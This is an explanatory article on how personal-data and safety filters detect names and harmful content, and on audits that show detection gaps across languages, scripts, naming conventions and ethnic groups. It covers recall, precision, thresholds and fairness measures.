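# How evenly privacy and safety filters protect people across languages, scripts and names

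## How privacy and safety filters work, and how to tell whether they protect people equally

Privacy and safety filters are programs that check text on its way into or out of a computer system and act on some of it. A privacy filter looks for personal data, also called PII (personally identifiable information), such as names, addresses, phone numbers and national ID numbers. A safety filter looks for harmful content, such as a request for help with building a weapon. In each filter, a detector marks something in the text and a rule determines what happens next. The system might delete the marked item, replace it with a label, block the whole message or pass it to a human reviewer. Companies that run AI assistants rely on these filters because they handle too much text for people to read.

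Researchers have studied name-finding much more in English than in most other languages, and a detector trained on English text relies on features that many languages don't have. A filter advertised with a single score may therefore work well for a customer named Ben Morgan and badly for one named Pushpa. Tests can measure whether this happens and how severe it is, but readers need to know how the filters work to understand the results.

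### Where the filters sit

A filter can act on the message a user types, on the answer before the user reads it, on the logs the company stores, and on the text that later trains a new model. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service that filters messages and answers. It is separate from the language model, works with any text model the customer picks, and runs during the same call as the model. It has two modes for personal data: block mode rejects a request that contains personal data, while mask mode lets the request through but replaces a name with a tag such as NAME-1.

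Privacy Filter is a free model that marks personal data, mainly in stored text. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists uses such as cleaning text before storage, preparing text for training, and redacting support transcripts and application logs. OpenAI also uses a customised version in its own privacy work.

The harm from a miss depends on where it happens. A name missed in an incoming message reaches the model, while one missed in a log stays there and could be exposed in a breach. *Behind the Mask*, an audit of name masking (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022), cites earlier work in which language models revealed private information left in their training text.

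A guard model is a separate classifier that labels a user's message or an assistant's answer as safe or unsafe. A refusal is the assistant's own decision not to comply, expressed in words such as "Sorry, I can't help with that." *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts an error message or no output as a block by the system, and a written apology as a refusal by the model. It detects apologies by searching the first 20 characters of the output for English phrases like "sorry" and "I cannot". This works for an English test, but a multilingual test that used the same rule would miss refusals written in Thai.

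### How a program finds personal data

The oldest automatic detectors use patterns and lists. A pattern describes the shape of an item, for example three digits, a dash, two digits, a dash and four digits for a US social security number. A list holds known names. Mansfield and colleagues note that lists miss names that aren't in them, and that hand-written rules cover more cases but break easily. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a report on a multilingual detector, points out that rules written for one country also don't carry over to others, because phone numbers, tax IDs, addresses and passports have different formats in different countries.

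A trained token classifier, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, learns from labelled examples instead. Privacy Filter splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes 33 scores for each token, using the words on both sides as context. One score is for "not personal data". The other 32 cover every combination of eight categories (person, address, phone, email, web address, date, account number, and secrets such as passwords) and four positions (the token begins an item, lies inside it, ends it, or is the whole item). In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" should score highest as the beginning of a person's name and "Morgan" as the end of one. The program then picks the best sequence of labels for the whole text, ruling out impossible sequences such as an end without a beginning. It outputs a list of spans, which are the stretches of text it has marked as single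 items.

The third approach is to ask a general language model to list the personal data in a text. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a test of five detectors in 25 languages, did this with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models don't reliably give the position of each item they find, so the testers had to search the original text for every returned string. If a model standardizes the spelling of an unusual name, the search fails and the find doesn't count. Large models are also expensive to run, which is the main reason *REDACT* tested only 1,000 of its 13,427 records. The cost would be higher still for a company with millions of log entries.

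Many products combine these approaches. Microsoft's open-source Presidio uses patterns and named entity recognition (NER), which marks the names of people, places and organisations in text. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a machine-learning detector that customers can extend with their own patterns. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines patterns with a language model for 13 low-resource locales, places whose languages have little digital text and few labelled examples.

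### The cues that give a name away

English sentences often contain several clues that help software detect names. In "Please call Dr. Ben Morgan tomorrow", the name is capitalized, spaces separate the words, "Dr." is a person's title, "Ben" is on any list of common names, and "call" is often followed by a person.

Arabic has no capital letters. *A Panoramic Survey of Natural Language Processing in the Arab World* (2020) lists this among the main difficulties in finding names in Arabic text, along with names that look like adjectives. It also mentions a workaround in which researchers linked Arabic entries in knowledge bases to the matching English entries and carried the English capitals over. *A Survey on Arabic Named Entity Recognition* (Qu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes further problems. Small words such as "and" or "for" attach to the next word, so "and Muhammad" is a single string,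 and a plain search for the name as a whole word misses it. Most modern writers leave out the short vowels, so one written form can stand for several different words. People also write the same name in different ways, and *Rule-and Dictionary-based Solution for Variations in Written Arabic Names in Social Networks* (2015) cites a linguist who identified twenty reasons for this. One is that some writers use a long-vowel letter for a short vowel that others leave out.

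Hindi has spaces between words but, again, no capital letters. *HiNER* (Murthy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of labelled Hindi sentences, gives the example of Pushpa, which is both a common woman's name and the word for "flower". In English, a capital letter usually distinguishes the name Rose from the flower. Hindi word order is also free, so a word's position is a weak clue to whether it is a name, and spellings vary by region.

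Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that works with words has to infer where they begin and end. *Incorporating Uncertain Segmentation Information into Chinese NER for Social Media Text* (Jia, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentence that begins 南京市长江大桥. The sentence is about a mayor on an inspection, so the correct split is "Nanjing / mayor / Jiang Daqiao". A popular word-splitting program instead produced "Nanjing City / Yangtze River Bridge", and a name detector that relies on this split will miss the mayor's name.

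Jia and colleagues also tested adding such splits to a detector that reads single characters. On formal text, the splits raised the share of real names and places that the detector found from 85.8% to 88.1%. On posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, the share fell from 53.5% to 51.8%, because the splitting program makes more mistakes on informal writing. People's messages to a chatbot are probably more like the Weibo posts than the formal text.

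Written Thai marks fewer boundaries than Chinese. According to *PyThaiNLP* (2023), which describes a Thai software toolkit, the usual writing style has no spaces or other marks between words, or even between sentences. *khammoon* (Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of รอบอก, which means "chest measurement" or "wait to tell" depending on where the reader divides it. Its three annotators, trained on a detailed rulebook, agreed almost perfectly on where to divide ordinary text. Their remaining disagreements were concentrated in four groups, one of which was proper names and transliterated brand names.

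Detectors won't necessarily fail in these languages, because modern models use context much more than older ones did. Qu and colleagues note that language models pre-trained on Arabic have eased the short-vowel problem, and when Jia and colleagues built their detector on a pre-trained model, the share it found on Weibo rose above 70%. More training text and labelled examples can partly make up for missing cues, but the languages that lack cues often lack labelled text too. Some 342 million people speak Hindi, yet before HiNER, the largest human-labelled Hindi collection among those Murthy and colleagues compare contained 4,235 names of people.

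### Names that don't fit the form

A detector also learns from its training examples what a full name normally looks like, and in much English text that is a given name followed by a family name. W3C, which sets web standards, has collected examples for web form designers of names that don't follow this pattern, and these names are just as difficult for detectors to handle.

Many people in parts of southern India, Malaysia and Indonesia have a single name. When a form requires a family name, some type "." or "Mr." to get past it. A single name also gives a detector less information. Mansfield and colleagues found that detectors missed full names less often than given names alone, and thought the extra information was the likely reason. However, the full names they tested belonged to members of the US Congress, and those names presumably appear often in training text.

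Some people have a patronymic, a name built from a parent's. Björk Guðmundsdóttir is Björk, daughter of Guðmundur, and Icelanders wouldn't expect to call her Ms. Guðmundsdóttir. In the Malay name Isa bin Osman, "bin" means "son of", and the polite form is Mr. Isa. Russians have both a patronymic and a family name, and both change with the person's sex, so Boris Yeltsin's wife was Naina Yeltsina. Spanish speakers commonly have two family names. If a filter masks only "María José Carreño" in "María José Carreño Quiñones", it leaves her second family name exposed.

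In Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hungarian, the family name comes first. Vietnamese has the same order, but Nguyễn Tấn Dũng, a former prime minister, is called Mr. Dũng, after his given name. The southern Indian name Madurai Mani Iyer consists of a town, a given name and a caste, and a detector could easily label the first part as a place. The Japanese title "-san" and the Chinese word for "Mr." come after the name. Thais use nicknames that usually have nothing to do with their official names, so a message about "Maew" may be about Thaksin Shinawatra.

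Converting a name to the Latin alphabet also makes it harder to match. The Japanese surname 東海林 can be read as Tōkairin or Shōji, and at least three other surnames are also read as Shōji. Mohammed, Muhammad and Mohamed are the same name in Arabic, but a list that contains only one of these spellings doesn't cover the others.

English also has names that double as ordinary words. Major, Royal, Said, In and Do were among the given names that Mansfield and colleagues found hardest to detect.

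OpenAI's list of likely misses is similar to W3C's. It includes uncommon names, regional naming conventions, initials and references with many honorifics. OpenAI also warns that performance may drop outside English and the Latin script.

### Recall, precision, F1 and the threshold

Suppose a customer-service transcript contains ten personal names. Five have a form that was common in the detector's training data and five have a rare form. The detector gives each possible name a score between 0 and 1 and marks those that score above a threshold the operator chooses.

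| Threshold | Spans marked | Real names among them | Recall | Precision | F1 | Common forms found | Rare forms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Recall is the share of the real items that the detector finds. At a threshold of 0.5 it finds eight names out of ten, so recall is 0.80 and the miss rate, one minus recall, is 0.20. Precision is the share of the marked items that are real, here also eight out of ten. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

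F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a high F1 by marking everything. OpenAI reports precision of 94.04% and recall of 98.04% for Privacy Filter on one benchmark, which gives an F1 of 96%.

An operator who wants the best F1 in the table will choose 0.5. At that setting, every missed name has a rare form. Lowering the setting to 0.3 closes the gap but adds four more false marks, which means the filter removes harmless words (over-blocking). Guard models have a similar control. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a guard model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gives results for a strict mode, which counts controversial cases as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. Two published scores for the same model can differ simply because they were measured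 in different modes.

Scores can also differ because testers define a correct detection differently. Vats and colleagues scored Privacy Filter at 0.51 F1 when any overlap with the right span and type was enough, and at 0.17 when the span had to match exactly. The lenient rule counts it as a success when the filter masks "Carreño" but leaves "Quiñones" in the same name. The test data may also have flaws. In *REDACT*, the division of full names into parts is reliable for a given name plus a surname but less reliable for patronymics and compound surnames, where a test of equal protection most needs it to be accurate.

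### How a gap grows, and how it hides

Say a detector has recall of 0.97 for one group of names and 0.80 for another. The difference is 17 percentage points for a single mention, but names come up repeatedly in a conversation, and one missed mention is enough to identify somebody. If the detector misses each mention independently, the chance that it misses at least one of n mentions is 1 − recallⁿ. For five mentions, that is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, in the first group and 1 − 0.80⁵, or 67%, in the second. For ten mentions, it is 26% and 89%.

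A detector's misses often aren't independent, because the name it missed in the first line of a text is the same name it has to detect in the fifth. Mansfield and colleagues put thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer-service chats and found that given names with a second meaning in English went undetected 42% of the time, compared with 24% for other given names. The sentence mattered even more, with average miss rates ranging from 6% in the easiest sentence to 100% in the hardest.

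At the extreme, a detector either always finds a given name or always misses it. The chance that it misses at least one mention then stays at 3% for the first group and 20% for the second, however often the name appears. Most people are better protected than they would be at 14% and 67%, but for a fifth of the second group, the detector misses every mention of their names in every document. Real detectors presumably fall between these extremes, and a test that uses each name only once can't show where.

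Averages hide these differences. If 90% of the text belongs to the first group, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.953, which looks excellent despite the second group's recall of 0.80. Averaging across kinds of data has the same effect. In the *REDACT* test, Presidio's overall F1 was already poor at 0.20, but its recall on the most sensitive categories, such as religion and health, was only 0.07.

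The remedy is to report results for each group separately, which requires enough examples from each. A recall of 0.80 measured on 50 names has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Vats and colleagues had 40 records per language, which they say was the main limitation of their design.

### What equal protection could mean

Equal protection can mean equal recall, where a name or a harmful request has the same chance of detection whichever group it belongs to. Mansfield and colleagues measure how far a filter falls short of this with the false negative equality difference, which is the average distance between each group's miss rate and the miss rate for the whole dataset. In the invented case above, the overall miss rate is 4.7% and the groups' rates are 3% and 20%, so the distances are 1.7 and 15.3 points and the average is 8.5 points. A detector that misses 40% of the names in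 both groups is too unreliable to trust, but its equality difference is zero, the best possible score.

Equal protection can also mean equal false-alarm rates, where the filter wrongly flags the same share of harmless text in every group. This matters to people whose ordinary questions get blocked or whose real names a website rejects. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, can still differ between groups. For example, a guard model might check 1,000 messages in each of two languages, catching 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. If 100 messages are harmful in the first language, the model flags 90 correctly and 18 wrongly, for a precision of 0.83. If only 10 are harmful in the second, it flags 9 correctly and about 20 wrongly, so most of its flags are mistakes and precision drops to 0.31.

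Equalizing recall between two languages can make their false-alarm rates unequal. Lowering the threshold for the language with poor recall would raise both its recall and its false alarms. Both rates can be equal at a useful level only if the detector separates real items from harmless text equally well in both languages. Separate thresholds also require the system to identify which group a text belongs to, which is feasible for languages but much harder for the origin of a name in an English sentence.

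A different standard sets a minimum for every group, such as recall of at least 0.95 in each language the product supports. A detector with recall of 0.99 in English and 0.95 in Thai would pass, while one with 0.60 in both would fail. That seems right, because a person whose name leaks is no better off if other people's names leak as often. The standard also needs a limit on false alarms, since a filter that marks every word has perfect recall. Differences between groups still matter when all of them meet the minimum. If a name appears five times and each detection is independent, the chance that the filter misses it at least once is 5% at a recall of 0.99 and 23% at 0.95.

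## Names missed in customer-service messages and hospital notes

In a name-substitution audit, researchers put many names in turn into the same sentence and run each version through a detector. Only the name changes, so if the detector finds Emily but misses Latoya, the name must be the reason. Economists had already used this method to test employers and, as Mansfield and colleagues recount, found that identical résumés got fewer callbacks under names common among Black Americans.

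Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, tested six English name detectors on 123 given names, about 15 for each of eight groups. One detector recognized Black women's names 70% of the time and white men's names 96%. It used word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words) that had been through a process meant to remove gender and ethnic bias. The same kind of detector with ordinary vectors had a smaller gap, 89% against 97%.

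Missing vocabulary probably explains part of the gap. Five of the 16 Black women's names, including Lakisha and Latisha, weren't in the "debiased" vocabulary, and the detector recognized an unknown word as a name only 47% of the time. If those five names did no better than that, the other eleven averaged about 81%, still far below 96%. A third version, which builds its vectors from the letters of each word, recognized Black women's names 89% of the time and white men's 91%.

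Fifteen names per group is a small sample, and one unusual name can be mistaken for a group effect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an example from a different kind of audit, which used two names per group. The model gemma3 rated the pain of a patient named Greg Baker lower than anyone else's, but rated the other white man's pain similarly to the remaining patients'. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, the model would have seemed to rate every minority patient's pain higher than a white man's.

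### Three masking products

Mansfield and colleagues tested three products that companies buy or install to mask personal data: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud Data Loss Prevention, and Microsoft's Presidio with a name detector built on the language model RoBERTa. They used 32 customer-service sentences and more than 4,000 names.

The names came from three sources. US mortgage applications provided given names and the race applicants reported, and New York City birth records from 2011 to 2018 provided children's names and the mother's race. A name from either of these sources counted as Black, for example, only if more than 75% of the people with that name were Black. The third source was the full names of members of Congress, who describe their own backgrounds publicly.

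Detectors might do better on common names, so the researchers selected names from mortgage data that were about equally common across groups. Asian and Pacific Islander names were too rare to match with Black and Hispanic ones, so the researchers compared them separately with white names.

| Source of names | Measure | Asian and Pacific Islander | Black | Hispanic | White (in Congress, white or other) |
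|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, first comparison | Number of names | – | 20 | 172 | 1,000 |
| | Missed by Amazon | – | 20.0% | 28.4% | 21.3% |
| | Missed by Google | – | 18.1% | 12.4% | 18.5% |
| | Missed by Presidio | – | 29.5% | 24.7% | 20.0% |
| Mortgages, second comparison | Number of names | 441 | – | – | 1,000 |
| | Missed by Amazon | 38.2% | – | – | 25.3% |
| | Missed by Google | 51.2% | – | – | 18.6% |
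| | Missed by Presidio | 29.2% | – | – | 25.8% |
| New York births | Number of names | 165 | 226 | 389 | 592 |
| | Missed by Amazon | 21.3% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 26.9% |
| | Missed by Google | 43.6% | 56.3% | 34.2% | 29.2% |
| | Missed by Presidio | 22.0% | 32.6% | 21.2% | 25.9% |
| Congress | Number of names | 16 | 56 | 48 | 419 |
| | Missed by Amazon | 23.0% | 15.2% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| | Missed by Google | 12.1% | 9.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
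| | Missed by Presidio | 11.7% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 7.7% |

The largest gap is in the second mortgage comparison, where Google missed about half of the Asian and Pacific Islander names and under a fifth of the white names. That gap and Amazon's are statistically significant, but Presidio's isn't. To test significance, the researchers compared the groups' average miss rates in each of the 32 sentences and checked whether one group's rate was higher too consistently for chance to explain. Because they ran 15 of these tests, they required a p-value below 0.003 instead of the usual 0.05.

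The results for Black names are less consistent. Among the mortgage names, Amazon missed Black names slightly less often than white ones, Google missed both about equally often, and Presidio missed Black names significantly more often. But that comparison included only 20 Black names. Among the New York names, all three products missed Black names most often, though only Google's gap between Black and white names was significant. Google missed 63% of Black girls' names and 25% of white boys'. The researchers didn't match the New York names for how common they were, so unusual names may explain part of this gap.

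Presidio was the most even of the three overall. It had no significant gap by gender, among members of Congress, or between Asian and white mortgage names. But it had the widest racial gap of the three in the first mortgage comparison, and it still missed between a fifth and a third of given names in every group. These results are from 2022, and all three products may have changed since.

### Nine detectors on hospital notes

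US hospitals generally have to remove names from patient records before sharing them for research. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well software does this on 100 discharge notes from the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health. The notes average about 13,000 characters, and the same names recur in them.

The researchers built 16 sets of names, each with 20 first names and 20 last names. The sets differed by gender, race, popularity, and the decade in which the first names were popular. The researchers filled the notes with these names, producing 16,000 test notes with 116,160 mentions. The most popular US names were all in the white group, so the researchers compared racial groups using only names of medium popularity.

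The nine tools tested were three general language tools (spaCy, Stanza and flair), three commercial services (from Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three free programs made for medical records (NeuroNER, Philter and MIST). Recall, the share of name mentions detected, ranged from 0.63 for spaCy to 0.97 for flair. A note contained about seven name mentions, so flair missed roughly one in every five notes, Google's service one per note, and spaCy nearly three per note.

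Eight of the nine detectors had a significant gap by race. NeuroNER had the widest, with recall on Asian names about 9 percentage points below its average. The commercial services all did better on white and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones, but no group was more than 4.4 points from a service's average. These gaps are much smaller than most of those in the customer-service test, probably because hospital notes contain full names and more context, while a chat message may contain only a given name and little context.

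A name's popularity affected how well all nine detectors did, and for Amazon and spaCy it mattered more than race. Gender made little difference. The detectors did as well or slightly better on women's names, and the largest difference from average was 1.3 points. Some of the statistically significant gaps are too small to worry about. With more than 100,000 mentions, even flair's gender difference of 0.3 points was significant.

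The rule-based tool Philter treated all four racial groups the same, but its precision was 0.23, so more than three quarters of what it marked as names were something else. A hospital that used it would lose a lot of medical information.

### Rare, short and ambiguous names

The number of labelled examples in the training data can't fully explain which names detectors miss. Mishra and colleagues counted their test names in a collection of news articles that many English detectors learn from. White men's names appeared 148 times, Hispanic men's 89 times, white women's 17 times and Black women's not at all. Yet most of the detectors recognized white women's names about as well as white men's, while Hispanic men's names did worse. Detectors also learn about names from the much larger body of unlabelled text used to build their word vectors.

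Rarity in the population doesn't fully explain the gaps either. Google's and Amazon's gaps on Asian names remained after Mansfield and colleagues matched names by how common they were. Xiao and colleagues included white first names that appeared exactly five times in US records for the 2000s, such as Leslee and Marti. On average, the detectors found these names more often than Asian names of medium popularity.

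The match is imperfect, though, because a name that is uncommon in the US can be common in text from other countries. Neither study could count names in the commercial products' training data.

Short names are hard to find, and many Asian names are short when written in English. Of the Asian names that the masking products missed most often, nearly all had two letters. The products did best on names of six or seven letters. But Mansfield and colleagues found that, at almost every name length, the products still missed Asian names more often than Hispanic and white ones. Length also matters in real documents. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* tested a redactor on reports of drug side effects. The redactor caught all the longer names in 39 of 43 reports, and all the shorter ones in 28 of 37.

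Names that are also English words are a third problem, which affects some groups more than others. The masking products missed the Asian-associated name Joy 60% less often than the Black-associated name Blessing, and Georgia 25% less often than Egypt. Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of this ambiguity with five such first names per group, including Cliff and June for white people, Prince and Ivory for Black people, and Long and Can for Asian people. For every detector except Stanza, the groups stayed in roughly the same order as before. The researchers concluded that ambiguity explains many misses but not necessarily the racial gap. Five names per group is weak evidence for that, and the groups' names weren't equally ambiguous, since "can" is a far more common word than "cliff".

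Detection also depends on the surrounding text. Most detectors did better when a name matched the gender the note implied, for example after "Mrs." Two of the hardest notes contained long medication histories with names scattered among them and almost no helpful context nearby.

### Training on a wider range of names

If detectors miss names because they have seen too few like them, more varied training should help. Xiao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning spaCy and NeuroNER, which means training the existing models further. They used 1,000 hospital notes filled with 160 diverse names, ten from each of their 16 sets, and tested the models on the other ten names from each set. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on the same kind of notes filled with 160 of the most popular names.

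The table gives recall and the groups' average distance from it, in percentage points.

| Detector | Names used in fine-tuning | Recall | Difference by race | Difference by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | None | 0.62 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| spaCy | Popular | 0.74 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| spaCy | Diverse | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| NeuroNER | None | 0.95 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| NeuroNER | Popular | 0.87 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
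| NeuroNER | Diverse | 0.98 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Training on diverse names cut NeuroNER's racial difference by more than half. It reduced spaCy's only slightly, by an amount within the variation between training runs. Still, spaCy's overall miss rate fell from 38% to 5%, which is a big gain in privacy for everyone. Training on popular names made both detectors much less even and NeuroNER worse overall. A company that fine-tunes a detector on its own records could cause the same problems without noticing if most of its customers have common names.

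### Racial categories and substituted names

These audits sort names into crude US racial categories. In the second mortgage comparison, the "Asian and Pacific Islander" group included some of the easiest names (Nguyen and Rajesh) and some of the hardest (Man, My and So), so the group's average describes none of them well.

Guessing a person's race from a name is also unreliable. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared such guesses with the race that voters in Florida and North Carolina had reported for themselves. A standard method that uses surnames and addresses was right 68% of the time, and the best language model was right 85%. The audits avoid most of this problem by starting from names whose holders mostly reported the same race and measuring how often a detector misses those names.

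But that choice leaves out a lot of people, since only 21 of the roughly 4,200 given names in the mortgage data met the 75% threshold for Black names. Black and white customers named James get the same protection, so the measured gap applies to people with distinctive names, and the gap between the average Black and the average white customer must be smaller. Both large audits also took their racial labels for adults' given names from the same mortgage data, which underrepresents people who can't afford a home.

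Swapping names into a text could make it unnatural, but the swap did little harm to detection in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for the company that makes the replacement software, ran 11 detectors on documents before and after replacing personal details with realistic substitutes. The detectors found 75.9% of the original items and 74.7% of the substitutes. They usually found substitutes from Faker, a free program that generates names and addresses, more easily than the originals. Presidio's recall, for example, rose from 75.9% to 78.9%. An audit that uses Faker names therefore probably makes detectors look slightly better than they are.

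Redaction tools also miss names in real documents. The redactor of side-effect reports left part of a name visible in 13 of the 71 reports that contained one. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) found in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* that 3.3% of police reports still contained a name or an explicit racial description after their own tool redacted them. Real documents are much less useful for measuring gaps between groups, because a fair comparison needs many names from each group in similar sentences.

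### Language models as redactors

*Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), which introduced the AmBench test of ambiguous names, points out that the demographic gaps in the older audits come from tools that aren't large language models. The only large language model tested in those audits is in an appendix, where Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the names in their hospital notes. Its recall and precision were both 0.98, better than any of the nine detectors. The racial difference was 0.1 points and not significant, and GPT-4 had almost no trouble with names like Prince and Long. There were still small differences of 0.6 points by gender and 0.7 points by decade.

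In a newer study, *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) grouped names by language instead of race. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 English hospital notes with US-style personal details, then tested them on notes with names typical of other languages. They also tested the much larger Llama-70B, using written instructions instead of fine-tuning. The table shows recall on women's names. Results for men's names were mostly within five points of those for women's names.

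| Detector | British | French | Spanish | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small language model | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| ClinicalBERT, BERT with extra training on hospital notes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Presidio | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-70B, with instructions only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

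The gaps persist in small models, and some are very large. BERT found every British name but only about half the Bengali ones. ClinicalBERT is the same size and was trained on the same US-style names, yet it found 94% of the Bengali names, so a buyer can't infer one model's gaps from another's. Presidio, the most even product in the 2022 customer-service test, had a 25-point gap between British and Bengali names.

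Llama-70B had practically no gap, but it masked too much. Across all kinds of personal data, its precision ranged from 0.62 on notes with Hindi details to 0.81 on notes with Mandarin ones, while BERT's was 0.99. It also took more than three and a half hours to process 100 notes, compared with 67 seconds for BERT. GPT-4's precision of 0.98 suggests that a large model doesn't have to mask too much, although GPT-4 only had to find names, which is easier.

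Large, recent models don't always have good recall either. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model missed 22% of the names in texts unlike those in the main test set, while spaCy missed 5%. The paper doesn't break that result down by group. The tests by Zambare and colleagues don't include African American names as a group, so they can't show whether newer systems still have the gaps that Google's product had on Black children's names in 2022. They also don't cover the strongest models on sale in late 2026.

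More varied training again helped small models a great deal. When Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on details from several languages but not Bengali, its recall on all personal data in the Bengali-style notes was 0.995, up from 0.75 with US-style training alone. Bengali wasn't completely new to the model, because the training included Hindi and the two languages share many names. Mandarin is a harder test because none of the other languages has similar names. Varied training without any Mandarin examples still raised recall for Mandarin from 0.80 to 0.993 with BERT and from 0.87 to 0.951 with ClinicalBERT.

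## Names that look like places, companies or minerals

GPT-4 found nearly all the names in Xiao and colleagues' hospital notes, which contain plenty of context to help a detector. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* tested language models on a much harder benchmark, AmBench, which contains over 12,000 real but mostly unfamiliar names. Each is one letter away from the name of a country, company, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. The names appear in short texts that could be about a person or a thing.

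### Adomite and Albanir

One example begins "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." The next sentence mentions a culprit who was probably there for a few days before leaving. Adomite is a real surname, but GPT models labelled it a substance. The name resembles adamite, a mineral, and many other mineral names end in "-ite". People also find traces of substances more often than traces of people. The label is understandable, since a detective could write the same two sentences about dust on the floor. But no substance called adomite exists, so the models are relying on what the word looks like.

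This tendency is called name regularity bias, and researchers had earlier found it in BERT, an older language model. A model shows the bias when it gives a person's name the label that a similar-looking place, company or mineral would get in the same text.

Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, is one letter away from Albania. The researchers imagine a company that uses a language model to summarize a meeting and remove employees' names. The model removes Williams but misclassifies Albanir as the country and leaves it in, and the company sends the summary to the rest of the staff.

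### What the models missed

The researchers collected names from genealogy websites and public databases and kept those that become the name of a thing when one letter changes. They dropped every name that Wikidata, a public database, also lists as a thing. AmBench therefore leaves out names like Jordan and tests a different problem from the one posed by names in hospital notes that are also English words.

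GPT-4o wrote the two-sentence texts. Two people checked that each one made sense whether the name referred to a person or a thing, and the researchers kept five texts for each of the five types. A country-like name might appear in "I deeply care about Lebya in every way", followed by a sentence about "she". The company texts refer to "the manager", and the mineral texts to "the subject". For comparison, the researchers used 200 of the most popular US first names of the past century.

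The test covered 12 language models, the older name tagger Flair and a commercial product, PrivateAI. The language models got their instructions from Rescriber, a tool that helps people remove personal data from their chatbot messages. The table shows how often, in percent, seven of these systems labelled the name as a person. The averages give the five types equal weight.

| Detector | Country | Company | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | Average | Not detected at all (average) | Popular US names |
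|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0 | 47.1 | 65.4 | 3.2 | 36.2 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 67.6 | 86.5 | 47.3 | 89.2 | 77.6 | 9.4 | 99.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.8 | 74.4 | 10.2 | 49.4 | 57.2 | 31.0 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3 | 64.7 | 96.7 | 57.5 | 93.3 | 82.1 | 8.9 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.7 | 45.5 | 95.7 | 60.9 | 90.5 | 78.1 | 2.2 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8 | 80.2 | 97.4 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 78.9 | 15.1 | 86.6 |
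| Flair | 92.9 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 80.8 | 76.4 | 0.6 | 96.5 |

The researchers report that recall was 20 to 40% lower for AmBench names than for popular names. The drop was even larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was only 8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, partly because that model was bad at recognizing popular names.

Newer models generally did better. Google's Gemini went from 48% to 78% in one generation, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini beat GPT-4o by 25 points. Precision didn't improve in the same way. Larger models weren't always better, since GPT-5 recognized 87% of the country-like names and the smaller GPT-5-mini recognized 98%. All the models in the table are at least a year old, so today's best models would probably score higher.

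A wrong label doesn't always expose a name. DeepSeek R1 labelled 54% of the company-like names as organizations but failed to detect only 0.2% of them, so a filter that masks both people and organizations would still have hidden nearly all of them. Mineral-like names are more likely to be exposed. GPT-5-mini failed to detect 38% of them and GPT-4o 84%. Rescriber's instructions are probably part of the reason. They list categories of personal data to look for, including places and organizations but not minerals, so a model that mistakes Adomite for a mineral has no category to report it under.

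Flair mislabelled many names but almost always marked them as names of some kind. A company could therefore run Flair alongside a language model and mask everything that either one marks. The researchers suggest combining the two, though they don't expect this to guarantee protection. The combined filter would also remove many real places and companies, which makes the text less useful.

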